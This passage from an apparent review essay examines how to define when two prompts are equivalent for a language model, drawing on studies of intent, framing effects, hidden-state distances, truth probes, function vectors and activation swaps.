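The ten wordings were also not perfectly equivalent. Two people checked 200 paraphrases, and one judged that 5% changed the intent, the other 9%. They agreed on 89% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans rightly attribute the low kappa to the rarity of negative verdicts. Even so, the annotators hardly agreed on which paraphrases changed the intent. At least one of them rejected 25 pairs, but both rejected only three of those, when chance alone would have produced about one. Kunievsky and Evans accept that these changes in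 intent may distort the absolute shares, but argue that they are less likely to explain differences between models that answered the same prompts.

### One wording, several goals

Pair (d) is based on an example from Kunievsky and Evans, who count its two prompts as expressions of one intent. But their formal definition has trouble with this pair because $\tau$ assigns exactly one intent to each prompt. Passengers on flight 718 and people meeting friends both send the prompt about Terminal B, and it has the same intent as the prompt about the flight only when a passenger sends it. A correct label would therefore have to depend on who is asking and on the departure board, as well as on the text.

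The consistency condition may also require more than a model can do. Without access to the departure board, a model can't determine that the two prompts lead to the same place, and sending the passenger to Terminal B would be a guess. This issue never arose in the experiment. GPT-4.1 had to confirm that two sentences had the same meaning as well as the same intent, so it would almost certainly have rejected pair (d). A further filter required the same grammatical subject or speaker. The experiment therefore tested close paraphrases, a much narrower category than prompts that share a goal, as in the airport example.

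Ambiguous requests raise the same problem even without outside facts. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call a question ambiguous if it has several interpretations that lead to different answers. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. In another example, a conversation about Silesia's history covers when Bohemia ruled it, and the next question is "What other state ruled it?" Depending on the period, the answer could be Greater Moravia, the early Polish state or the Holy Roman Empire.

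A natural repair is to give each prompt a probability for every possible intent $t$, instead of a single label. Two prompts are then equivalent if the probabilities match:

$$P(t \mid p_1) = P(t \mid p_2) \text{ for every intent } t$$

Under this definition, some edits that look harmless change the question. "Show thrillers with a 20M budget and horror films" uses the same words as the original, but most readers would now apply the budget only to the thrillers. A model should therefore return a different list, but a test that treats the two versions as equivalent would count the difference as an error.

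A tester can't reliably find such prompts by measuring how much a model's responses vary. Saparina and Lapata report that drawing several independent responses did not recover the different interpretations, and conclude that a model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity. A model may give the same answer every time because every response follows the same interpretation, so a small residual in the variance split isn't evidence that the prompt was clear.

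They solve this by training a model to list each interpretation with its own answer. The response serves every asker, so it can stay the same across wordings that favour different readings. After training, a model with four billion parameters found all the valid answers for 61% of ambiguous questions about conversations and 74% of ambiguous database requests. Before training, when instructed to list the interpretations, the same model did so for 45.5% and 3.8%. However, the trained model also gives some unnecessary answers. For unambiguous questions about conversations, only about 41% of the answers it listed matched the recorded one.

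### Wording as evidence

Two wordings with the same literal content can still point to different intents, because people don't choose their words at random. Psychologists met this problem long before anyone tested language models. According to the reference entry *Framing Effects*, researchers usually say a framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of a problem lead people to different decisions, and they commonly take it as a sign of incoherence. For example, people judge ground beef more favourably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat".

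Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that people who respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions aren't necessarily making an error. It is an error only if the descriptions are also information-equivalent, which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. As Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the beef example, "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is typically less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty. A shopper who responds differently to the two labels for this reason is using real information.

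Applied to prompts, the argument has four steps:

1. A good assistant uses everything in a prompt that helps to show what the asker wants.
2. People who want different things tend to phrase their requests differently.
3. So two prompts with the same literal content can make different intents likely.
4. If the best response depends on the intent, a good assistant may respond to the two prompts differently.

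Consider "How can I lower my LDL?" and "How can I lower my bad cholesterol?", which ask about the same substance. Suppose that 30% of the people asking are experts, and that 80% of experts but only 20% of novices use the technical term. The probability that someone who writes "LDL" is an expert is then

$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{technical}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%$$

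For the plain wording, the chance that the asker is an expert is $0.06/0.62$, or about 10%. Suppose a technical response is worth 10 points to an expert and 2 to a novice, and a plain one 6 to an expert and 8 to a novice. The technical response is then better on average when the asker is more than 60% likely to be an expert. So the assistant should give a technical response to the first prompt and a plain one to the second. A rewording test that compared the two responses would record the difference as prompt sensitivity.

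Kunievsky and Evans draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that in human writing, tone and word choice often go together with the writer's mood, personality or habits of communication. They see this as a source of error, because a model may learn to respond to the style when the intent hasn't changed. The disagreement is about whether what the style reveals changes the best response. For example, an asker's expertise affects how much to explain, but not which city is the capital of France.

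### The objection from fairness

A guess that is right on average can still be unfair to the people it gets wrong. In the cholesterol example, one novice in five writes "LDL". These novices are 14% of all askers, and they get a response that is hard to use, worth 2 points to them when a plain one would have been worth 8. The experts who write "LDL" are 24% of askers, and each gains 4 points. Tailoring the response raises its average value only from 7.40 to 7.52.

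Kunievsky and Evans worry that two people with the same intent may get systematically different results only because dialect, education, disability or writing in a second language leads them to phrase it differently. They note that developers can't anticipate every phrasing, and suggest using the articulation share as a warning sign.

They also apply their method to loan decisions, where five models had to approve or reject applicants or rate their risk. For Llama 70B, some wordings of the task shifted the decision for the same applicant, which is a serious fault in a lending system. But the experiment varied only the wording of the bank's instructions, so it doesn't show that applicants who write differently get different decisions.

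Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take a middle course. They argue that developers should train models for self-consistency, which means judging responses to related prompts together instead of one at a time. A model should give equivalent answers to paraphrases. For a question $q$ and two user backgrounds $b$ and $b'$ revealed earlier in the conversation, it should also satisfy

$$P(\cdot \mid b, q) \approx P(\cdot \mid b', q)$$

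but only where the background isn't relevant to the task. Pres and colleagues grant that models get much of their power from inferring things about users and responding accordingly. They don't ask for perfect consistency, and they leave open when it would cause harmful rigidity. When a model does adapt its responses to a group's values, they want users to supply the relevant profile or consent to it, and the model should not infer it from protected attributes such as race.

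In the cholesterol case, the assistant could likewise ask how much detail the person wants, or start with a plain response and offer a technical one. Either way, it would no longer have to guess from a single word. Asking adds a turn to the conversation, which is a reason not to do it for every request.

A tester can accept the argument from evidence and still fault a model for inconsistent answers, by choosing what to compare. If $V$ records only the medical advice and not the level of detail, the technical and plain responses count as the same. In the estimation experiment, $V$ recorded a single number. The asker's expertise doesn't change how many hours a planning department spends on events, so an inference about the asker is a poor justification for estimates ranging from 40 to over 100. A better one would be that some translations changed what "event coordination" covers, which is a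 fault in the pair of prompts, unrelated to who is asking.

Another option is to state the asker's background in the prompt. If both versions of the cholesterol question begin with "I have no medical training", the word "LDL" is no longer evidence of the asker's expertise. Any remaining difference between the responses must have another cause.

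## Equivalence by internal representation

Two prompts are representationally equivalent for a model if they produce the same internal states in the respects that matter. To apply this definition, a researcher must specify which states to compare and which differences to ignore. From shallowest to deepest, the options are the tokens, the hidden states at a chosen layer, the information a probe can extract from those states, and the components that cause the answer.

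### From tokens to causes

Two prompts $x$ and $x'$ are token-equivalent when $T(x) = T(x')$, where $T(x)$ is the list of token IDs that the tokenizer produces for $x$. They are then equivalent at every deeper level too, because the model performs the same computation on both. But an added space or a typo is enough to break token equivalence, so this definition is useless for choosing rewordings.

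Comparing hidden states allows some tolerance. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the hidden state of the last token at layer $\ell$, $d$ a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference a researcher will accept. The condition is

$$d\big(h_\ell(x),\, h_\ell(x')\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Researchers usually compare the model's internal states at the last token because only that token's state can reflect the whole prompt, and because prompts of different lengths have no natural token-by-token match. They are free to choose the layer, the distance measure and the tolerance.

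A probe $g$ predicts one property from a hidden state, such as whether a statement is true. Two prompts are equivalent for that probe if $g(h_\ell(x)) = g(h_\ell(x'))$. This definition ignores differences of style that don't affect the property, but it also ignores nearly every other difference. For example, a truth probe should give the same output for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Water contains hydrogen". A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

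The causal definition addresses that last problem. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer, and let $f(x;\, s \leftarrow s(x'))$ be its answer when a researcher runs it on $x$ but overwrites some internal state $s$ with the value that $s$ had on $x'$. Two wordings are equivalent for a task, with respect to $s$, if for every item in the task

$$f(x;\, s \leftarrow s(x')) = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x';\, s \leftarrow s(x)) = f(x')$$

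Swapping a state that plays no part in the answer never changes the answer, so a researcher also has to show that $s$ matters by swapping in $s$ from a prompt with a different request and checking that the answer changes. The state $s$ also can't be the last token's final hidden state, because overwriting that state gives the next-token probabilities of the other prompt, which reduces the test to output equivalence.

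The words "every item" are needed for cases like pair (b). A state that encodes "Paris" could be moved from the question about the Louvre to the question about France's capital without changing the answer. The corresponding questions about Australia's opera house and its capital have different answers, Sydney and Canberra, so moving a state from one to the other should change the answer.

Researchers who look inside models rarely use internal representations to decide which prompts are equivalent. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) define a formal relation $x \sim x'$ that holds when two inputs differ by a transformation that preserves meaning. They decide which inputs are equivalent before testing which parts of the hidden states respect the relation. Romanou and colleagues come closest to an internal standard by adding a similarity check "to investigate model notions of semantic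 equivalence", but their definition still depends on the gold answer. The other studies in this section report internal differences as evidence about prompts that their designers had already matched in some other way.

This restraint makes sense because an internal standard is circular in the same way as output equivalence. If a typo greatly changes a model's hidden states, the prompts with and without it no longer count as equivalent, so the wrong answer that follows does not count as a failure.

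### Distance and the Taylor bound

Liu and Chu offer a mathematical account of how distance between hidden states turns into a different answer. They treat the log probability of a next token $y$ as a function of the hidden state $h$ at some layer. If two prompts produce states $h_0$ and $h_1$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) = \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0) + \text{remainder}$$

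The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ records how quickly the log probability changes as the state moves in each direction. For a short enough step the remainder is negligible. What is left is a product of two vectors, which equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than 1, so

$$\big|\Delta \log \pi(y)\big| \;\lesssim\; \big\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big\| \cdot \big\|h_1 - h_0\big\|$$

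As an invented example, a gradient of length 0.02 and a distance of 70 give a bound of 1.4 nats, so the probability of the correct token could differ between the two prompts by a factor of up to about four ($e^{1.4} \approx 4.1$).

Liu and Chu computed both factors in open models of up to four billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 examples from each of five datasets. In the later layers the gradient is smaller but the distance is much larger, and their product tends to rise with depth. The bound correlated strongly with PromptSensiScore, an existing output-based measure of prompt sensitivity.

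They argue that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier, ResNet-101, mostly moves pictures of the same class closer together as it processes them. But they scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring the image distances, and two such vectors can't be more than 2 apart. The distance of about 70 in Llama3.2-3B must therefore come from unscaled vectors, so the comparison partly reflects vector length.

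The bound has two weaknesses. First, it comes from a Taylor expansion, which is reliable for short steps. Nobody has shown that a step of 70 is short in this space, so the inequality is only approximate. Second, a large upper bound doesn't show that the actual change is large. If the state moves at right angles to the gradient, the first-order effect is zero however far it moves.

Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at one layer and found that prompt sensitivity consistently fell. This supports a causal role for the distance, though finding no effect would have been surprising, since a prompt can affect a model's answer only through the hidden states.

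More importantly for equivalence, they also found that changing the template usually altered the model's next-token scores more than changing the question did, even though only the templates were supposed to mean the same thing.

### Rewording against change of meaning

A distance of 70, or any other distance, is hard to interpret without knowing how far the state moves when the meaning changes. Ahtesham and Zhong built a dataset of 1,400 original sentences for that comparison. Each sentence has about 24 rewordings in styles such as formal, casual and passive, and about 21 edits that change the meaning, for example by replacing an entity, negating a claim or altering a quantity. One such edit to "How is battery storage characterized in renewable energy?" replaces "battery" with "capacitor".

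They then trained 256 directions in a model's hidden-state space, which they call atoms. Training rewarded directions that could reconstruct the movement caused by a change of meaning, using only 32 of them at a time, and penalised any response to a rewording. If $A$ is the matrix of directions and $\Delta z$ the displacement of the hidden state from the original sentence, the selectivity of the directions is

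$$S/T = \text{average of } \frac{\|A^{\top}\Delta z_{\text{meaning}}\|^2}{\text{mean } \|A^{\top}\Delta z_{\text{rewording}}\|^2}$$

A value above 1 means the directions respond more to changes of meaning than to rewordings of the same sentence. On variants kept out of training, the value was above 1 in all seven models, ranging from 1.05 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B to 2.05 for GLM-4-9B.

In the controls, random directions gave a ratio between 0.57 and 0.86. Random directions capture about the same share of any movement, so this is close to the ratio for the whole hidden state. A typical rewording therefore moved the state further than a typical change of meaning. One likely cause is that the rewordings recast the whole sentence, while many of the meaning changes replaced a single word. Anyone who judged equivalence by raw distance would often rank "capacitor storage" as closer to the original than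 a casual paraphrase. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, did little better, at 0.58 to 0.93.

So the directions exist, but a researcher needs labelled examples to find them. When Ahtesham and Zhong removed the penalty on rewordings and kept only the reconstruction goal, the ratio fell to between 0.58 and 1.02. The labels came from outside the model under study, since Mistral-7B wrote the variants. The researchers checked a sample by hand and were satisfied with it, but did not filter the rest. They counted "What's the deal with battery storage in renewable energy?" as a rewording of the battery question, which is debatable because it could also be a request to explain a controversy.

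The directions generalize reasonably well. When a sentence and all its variants were left out of training, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, with only DeepSeek below 1. The ratio also stayed above 1 when the researchers trained on six of the eight rewording styles and tested on the other two.

Averages hide a serious gap, however. Ahtesham and Zhong break the ratio down by type of change for four models:

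| Model | Negation | Time | Quantity | Attribute | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 4.82 | 2.05 | 1.76 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama | 3.80 | 2.32 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen | 3.57 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 1.69 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Negation stands out clearly, which is useful because similarity scores easily miss a "not". Replacing one entity with another is harder to detect. Changing "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of Spain?" plainly changes the question, but even the trained directions respond less to this type of edit than to a paraphrase.

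A matching test indicates how usable the directions are for single pairs. For each rewording, the researchers looked for the nearest of the 1,400 originals. The correct one came first in 29% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 29% for principal components. These matches were far more accurate than chance but still wrong more than half the time.

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, used a different kind of measurement, which keeps track of every token in the prompt. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, subtract the average hidden state from each token's state to get a matrix $\tilde H$ with $D$ columns, one per dimension. The token covariance map is

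$$C = \frac{1}{D}\,\tilde H \tilde H^{\top}$$

A $T \times T$ table shows which of a prompt's $T$ tokens have hidden states that vary together. Its effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in the table. Across 14 models answering multiple-choice questions, the effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network, then rose again as blocks of the table linking the answer options to the context and to one another became prominent.

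The layer with the minimum stayed the same when Eliasof rewrote the instructions or reordered the options. It also stayed the same when irrelevant text replaced a wrong option, and when a wrong answer replaced the correct one. Because the measure hardly reacts to any change, its stability under rewording is not evidence that the model treats the prompts as equivalent.

The later layers do react, but to changes in wording as well as meaning. Edits that changed the meaning altered the relations among the answer options more than a superficial control did. Rewordings that kept the meaning also altered these relations strongly, sometimes more than the edits that changed it. Eliasof concludes that these comparisons do not separate content from surface form.

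A more tightly controlled comparison suggests the opposite. The original prompt is "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", with Alice and Bob as options. One edit changes "left of" to "right of", and the other renames the two people Clara and David throughout. All versions have the same number of tokens. In both models tested, reversing the relation changed the late geometry more than renaming did. This result is based on only 30 triplets of prompts for one model and 20 for the other. The statistic also takes into account which option is correct, and only the reversal moves the correct answer to the other option, so part of the effect follows from how Eliasof calculated it. The renaming also isn't a pure rewording, since it changes the correct answer from "Alice" to "Clara".

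### What a truth probe can read

Raw distance may be the wrong measure, because most of what changes in a hidden state could be harmless detail. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether the hidden state still separates true statements from false ones after the statements are altered. They took simple statements from a dataset called True-False, and made others by joining questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA to a right or wrong answer. Their edits included one to five typos, stray punctuation as often as every five characters, Yoda-style reversed word order, machine translation into French and Spanish, and negation.

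They used three methods to score statements for truth. Two were probes on the last token's hidden state, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), uses the model's output instead. It gives the model six worked examples, asks whether a statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. Each method is evaluated by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

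To put all the edits on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(u) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one in ten. Perplexity is a proxy for how well the training data covers a text, which outsiders usually can't check. The researchers could check it for OLMo, because its training data is public. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain six-token sequences that were rarer in the data (a correlation of −0.69).

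On the unedited True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. As perplexity rose, the AUC fell. The slope of the fitted line was −0.64 for P(True) and between −0.43 and −0.46 for the two hidden-state probes, whose figures trade places between the paper's text and its tables. The slopes for the neural-network probe varied widely by model and dataset:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
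|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

These numbers are more useful for ranking than for measurement. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1. They must have scaled the slopes some other way, so it isn't clear what −5.30 means in points of AUC.

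A flat slope is also ambiguous, because a probe whose AUC starts near 0.5, the level of chance, cannot get much worse. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUC started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. The same caution applies to Gemma 3 4B. Its linear probe has a slope of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.00, on all four datasets, which is what a probe at chance would produce. Among MMLU topics, virology's slope of −0.05 is weak evidence of robustness, because its AUC also started at 0.59. Sociology and world history are a fairer comparison, with starting values of 0.80 and 0.83. Their slopes were −0.57 and −2.04, but the history items were about ten times as long, so the difference may have little to do with the subject.

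Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of edit and tested it on other statements with the same kind of edit. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on clean statements and then applied it to altered ones. This choice affects what "equivalent" means at this level, because a fixed probe tests whether the model encodes truth in the same way in both versions, while a retrained probe tests whether it encodes truth at all in a form the probe can find. The two methods gave different results for negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, but Haller and colleagues found no loss when they retrained the probe, so the information was still there in a different form.

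Retraining makes the losses under typos and punctuation more informative because a change of direction alone can't explain them, but a change of layer still could. The researchers picked the best layer for each model and dataset using the unedited statements, then used that layer for the edited ones. If a model needs a few more layers to recognize a misspelled word, truth might become readable only in a layer after the one probed.

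Translation doesn't fit the general pattern. It barely raised perplexity but lowered the AUC more than the perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole drop. Mistakes by the translation program could explain some of the rest.

### Components that carry the task

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the attention heads that cause a model to perform a task when the prompt specifies it by demonstration and when it does so by instruction. Attention heads are small units that work in parallel within each layer and move information between tokens. For the task of naming capitals, a prompt could give a demonstration ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:") or an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city").

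They adapted a method called function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced for demonstrations in 2024:

1. Run the model on prompts for a task that it answers correctly, and record each head's average output at the last token, $\bar a$.
2. Build prompts that don't reveal the task. For demonstrations, shuffle the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago. For instructions, substitute unrelated text or an instruction for another task.
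3. On one of these uninformative prompts $\tilde p$, overwrite a single head's output $a$ with $\bar a$, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p;\; a \leftarrow \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

4. Rank the heads by their average effect and keep the top 20. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

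If the vector carries the task, adding it to the hidden state should make the model perform the task without an instruction. In the best models, adding vectors taken from instructions raised accuracy on prompts that contained only the query from below 20% to above 50%.

The models relied on mostly different attention heads when a task was specified by demonstrations than when it was specified by instructions. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were the same in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. That is still much more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in the 8B models would share 0.4 on average. Vectors built from the instruction heads, using their outputs on demonstrations, mostly lost less accuracy than vectors built from the demonstration heads, using their outputs on instructions.

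Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. The choice of heads also depends on the uninformative prompt, which differed between the two conditions.

Romanou and colleagues cite this study as evidence that formatting variations can lead to further differences deep inside a model, but it supports that claim only weakly. Demonstrations and instructions are different ways of specifying a task, not paraphrases, and a few examples leave open whether the task is to name the capital or, say, the seat of government. Davidson and colleagues came closer to testing paraphrases when they tried both short and long instructions. They saw so little difference in the top heads that they averaged the results,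 so reworded instructions may well engage nearly the same heads.

Shared heads would not be enough for equivalence. The top 20 come from effects averaged over all of the roughly 50 tasks, so the same heads serve for naming capitals and for every other task. The heads' output differs from task to task. A definition based on which heads are active would therefore count "Name the capital" and "Give the opposite" as equivalent instructions.

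### Swapping states between prompts

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, did the kind of swap that the causal definition requires, though for another purpose. They gave a model the same text with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" At one layer, they overwrote the last input token's hidden state with its value under the other question, then checked whether the model's answer followed the other question.

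Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether a simple geometric rule could replace the swap. For each pair of questions, they looked for a single transformation that turns the hidden states of all texts under one question into those under the other. Shifting every state by the same amount, or rotating and rescaling them together, explained much of the change. These operations preserve the shape of the arrangement, so texts that were relatively close together stay relatively close. They needed a more flexible transformation, which mixes dimensions, to nearly recover the arrangement that the second question produces. Calling two prompts equivalent whenever they differ only by a shape-preserving transformation would be too loose a definition, because it would ignore much of the difference between the questions about topic and emotion, which ask for different things.

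As they point out, the swap changes only one token's state at one layer, and the rest of the context still comes from the first prompt. This limit makes success harder in their experiment, where the answer has to change. But it makes success easier in a test of equivalence, where the answer has to stay the same, because every pair would pass if the swap were too weak to have any effect.

In one of Eliasof's experiments, two prompts had the same number of tokens and differed in only one answer option. Eliasof copied the hidden states of the new option into the run on the original prompt. This raised the new option's probability relative to the others far more than random changes of the same size did, but the option became the model's first choice in only about 10% of cases. Many of the new options were wrong answers, so the low figure doesn't mean the method failed. Still, a tester who recorded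 only the final choice would have seen no switch to the new option in most cases, even though the copied states came from a different prompt. A causal test should therefore compare probabilities, and report what the same swap does between prompts with different meanings.

Ahtesham and Zhong ran a graded test of this sort. They took a sentence whose meaning had been changed and removed the part of its hidden state that lay along its 32 most active directions. This moved the model's next-token probabilities back towards those for the original sentence, closing a median of 7% to 29% of the gap in KL divergence, depending on the model. Equally large changes along inactive directions had almost no effect. The active directions therefore influence the output, but most of the difference between the two sentences evidently lies outside them.

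### Layer, measure and threshold

The similarity check in *Brittlebench* shows what can go wrong when these choices are left unstated. Romanou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each original question and its edited version, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They took the average of 0.962 as a sign that the edits largely preserve meaning from a model's perspective as well as a person's.

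The embeddings came from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which the study did not test. It is related to the three Qwen models in the study, but its developers trained it specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together. It has no connection to the hidden states of Llama, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, yet that edit is included in the average similarity of 0.962. A high similarity in the embedding model therefore doesn't mean that Llama processed the two versions alike.

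There is also nothing to compare 0.962 with. The check left out the paraphrases, where a change of meaning is most likely, and it included no edits that changed the meaning on purpose. If replacing "France" with "Spain" also gives about 0.96, the figure is no evidence of equivalence. A better check would compare each rewording with small, deliberate changes of meaning to the same prompt:

$$\rho(x, x') = \frac{d\big(h_\ell(x),\, h_\ell(x')\big)}{\text{average of } d\big(h_\ell(x),\, h_\ell(x^*)\big) \text{ over changes of meaning } x^*}$$

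A rewording with $\rho$ well below 1 moves the model's internal state less than a change of meaning does. Using this ratio removes the arbitrary units, but the random-direction results from Ahtesham and Zhong suggest that many ordinary paraphrases would fail the test. A researcher would then have to restrict the comparison to trained directions, which again requires outside labels.

The result also depends on the layer. For Falcon3-7B, the selectivity of the trained directions was 1.31 at layer 4, rose to 1.91 at layer 12 and fell to 1.05 at layer 28, so a researcher could report a clear separation between rewording and change of meaning at one layer and almost none at another. For Gemma-2-9B, this ratio reached 14.03 at layer 4, but only because the response to rewordings there was close to zero. Ahtesham and Zhong rightly decline to treat that as the best layer.

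Even with the layer and the measure fixed, a judgment that two prompts are equivalent holds only for the model it was made on. Damaged statements hurt truth probes far more in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 8B version, but P(True) on the same True-False statements declined less steeply in the larger model (−0.37 against −0.64), so which model appears more sensitive to the damage depends on whether hidden states or outputs are measured. A test set selected using one model's internal states would not be a neutral test of another.

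Outside researchers mostly can't compare hidden states in commercial models, because developers don't give the public access to them. This is true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers can use an open model as a substitute, as *Brittlebench* did with its embedding model, but results differ so much between open models that they are a poor basis for guessing what happens inside a closed one.

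## When answers and internal states give opposite verdicts

A tester who compares a model's answers to two prompts, and also its hidden states, may get conflicting results. The table lists the four possible outcomes for two prompts that are equivalent by an outside standard, such as the gold answer or the asker's intent.

| Answers | Internal states | Under output equivalence | Under representational equivalence | Judged by the outside standard |
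|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | Equivalent | Equivalent | The model is consistent |
| Same | Different | Equivalent | Not equivalent | The model is consistent, but reached the answer differently |
| Different | Similar | Not equivalent | Equivalent | The model is inconsistent, and the cause probably lies late in the computation |
| Different | Different | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | The model is inconsistent, and the cause could lie anywhere |

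"Same" here means that the recorded answers match. The output distributions may differ, so some pairs in the top two rows could fail a strict test of output equivalence. Identical final states give identical next-token probabilities, so different answers can follow similar states only if the researcher compares an earlier layer or uses a measure that ignores part of the difference.

A good model should sometimes have different internal states for two prompts that it answers identically. In pair (b), the answer to both questions is Paris, but the questions concern different facts. Different states are a possible fault only when the prompts mean the same thing.

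### The same answer from different states

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take an image along with text, from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3 families. They kept the question fixed and altered the image by shifting it up to 16 pixels, padding or cropping its edges, rescaling it, rotating it by 30 degrees, or writing a phrase on it, such as "Answer is B", that always named an option the model had not chosen.

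They recorded how often the model's preferred option changed, and how far its last-layer hidden states moved. To give that movement a scale, they compared it with the average distance between the states for unrelated images. These are the results for two of the models on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images:

| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL-2B: answers changed | Qwen3-VL-2B: movement of state | Gemma-3-4B: answers changed | Gemma-3-4B: movement of state |
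|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 6.2% | 4% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Padded or cropped | 6.5% | 5% | 10.2% | 11% |
| Rescaled | 7.9% | 5% | 7.1% | 8% |
| Rotated | 12.2% | 9% | 17.3% | 20% |
| Phrase written on it | 19.2% | 78% | 20.3% | 18% |

In Qwen3-VL-2B, the written phrase left about four in five answers unchanged, yet on average it moved the model's internal state 78% as far as swapping in an unrelated image would. Wani and colleagues see this as instability that a test of answers can't detect.

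The 78% is weaker evidence than it looks. It averages over all the altered images, including those where the answer changed. Its standard deviation is 89 points, so a minority of very large movements may account for much of it. It also comes from the states of an answer that the model wrote in its own words, whereas the count of changed answers comes from scoring fixed options. If the model phrased its answer differently, that alone would change the states. When prompts asked the model to pick an option, the phrase still had the largest effect at the last token before the answer, but cosine similarity to the original was 0.918.

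Adding a phrase that tells the model what to answer is also not a harmless edit. Wani and colleagues themselves liken it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. Such a phrase should change the internal state of a model that can process it. The edits that come closer to preserving the question shifted Qwen3-VL-2B's internal state by only 4% to 9%, and even one of these, rotating the image, can change the right answer to a question about what is on the left.

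The phrase changed about as many answers in Gemma-3-4B as in Qwen3-VL-2B. But in Gemma it moved the internal state much less than in Qwen, and less than rotation did. So the size of the movement is a poor guide to how many answers will change, at least across models.

A tester who looks only at answers misses how close an answer came to changing. Suppose the chosen option leads the runner-up by 2 nats on the original image and by 0.1 on the altered one. The answer is the same, but another small edit could easily change it. The tester can catch this by recording the probabilities of the options, without looking inside the model. Differences in hidden states that don't affect the output matter mainly to people who use those states for something else. For example, a truth probe that monitors a model for false statements may stop working on edited inputs even though the model's answers stay the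 same.

### Different answers from similar states

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how many times it appears. Choosing the most probable token at each step, Llama-3.2-3B gave three different answers across five wordings of the instruction.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to follow the computation. This method applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there. The table shows which number scored highest before and after layer 26 of 28.

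| Wording | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The list, then "How many times…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| "Count 'apple' in…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Readings of 10 and 8 before layer 26 each led to a wrong answer under one wording and a right answer under another. With "Count the number of times", the reading changed from 10 to 14 in layer 26's feed-forward block, which processes each token's state separately. A linear probe also recovered the number of apples from the state at this layer almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly but that a later step keeps it from reaching the output.

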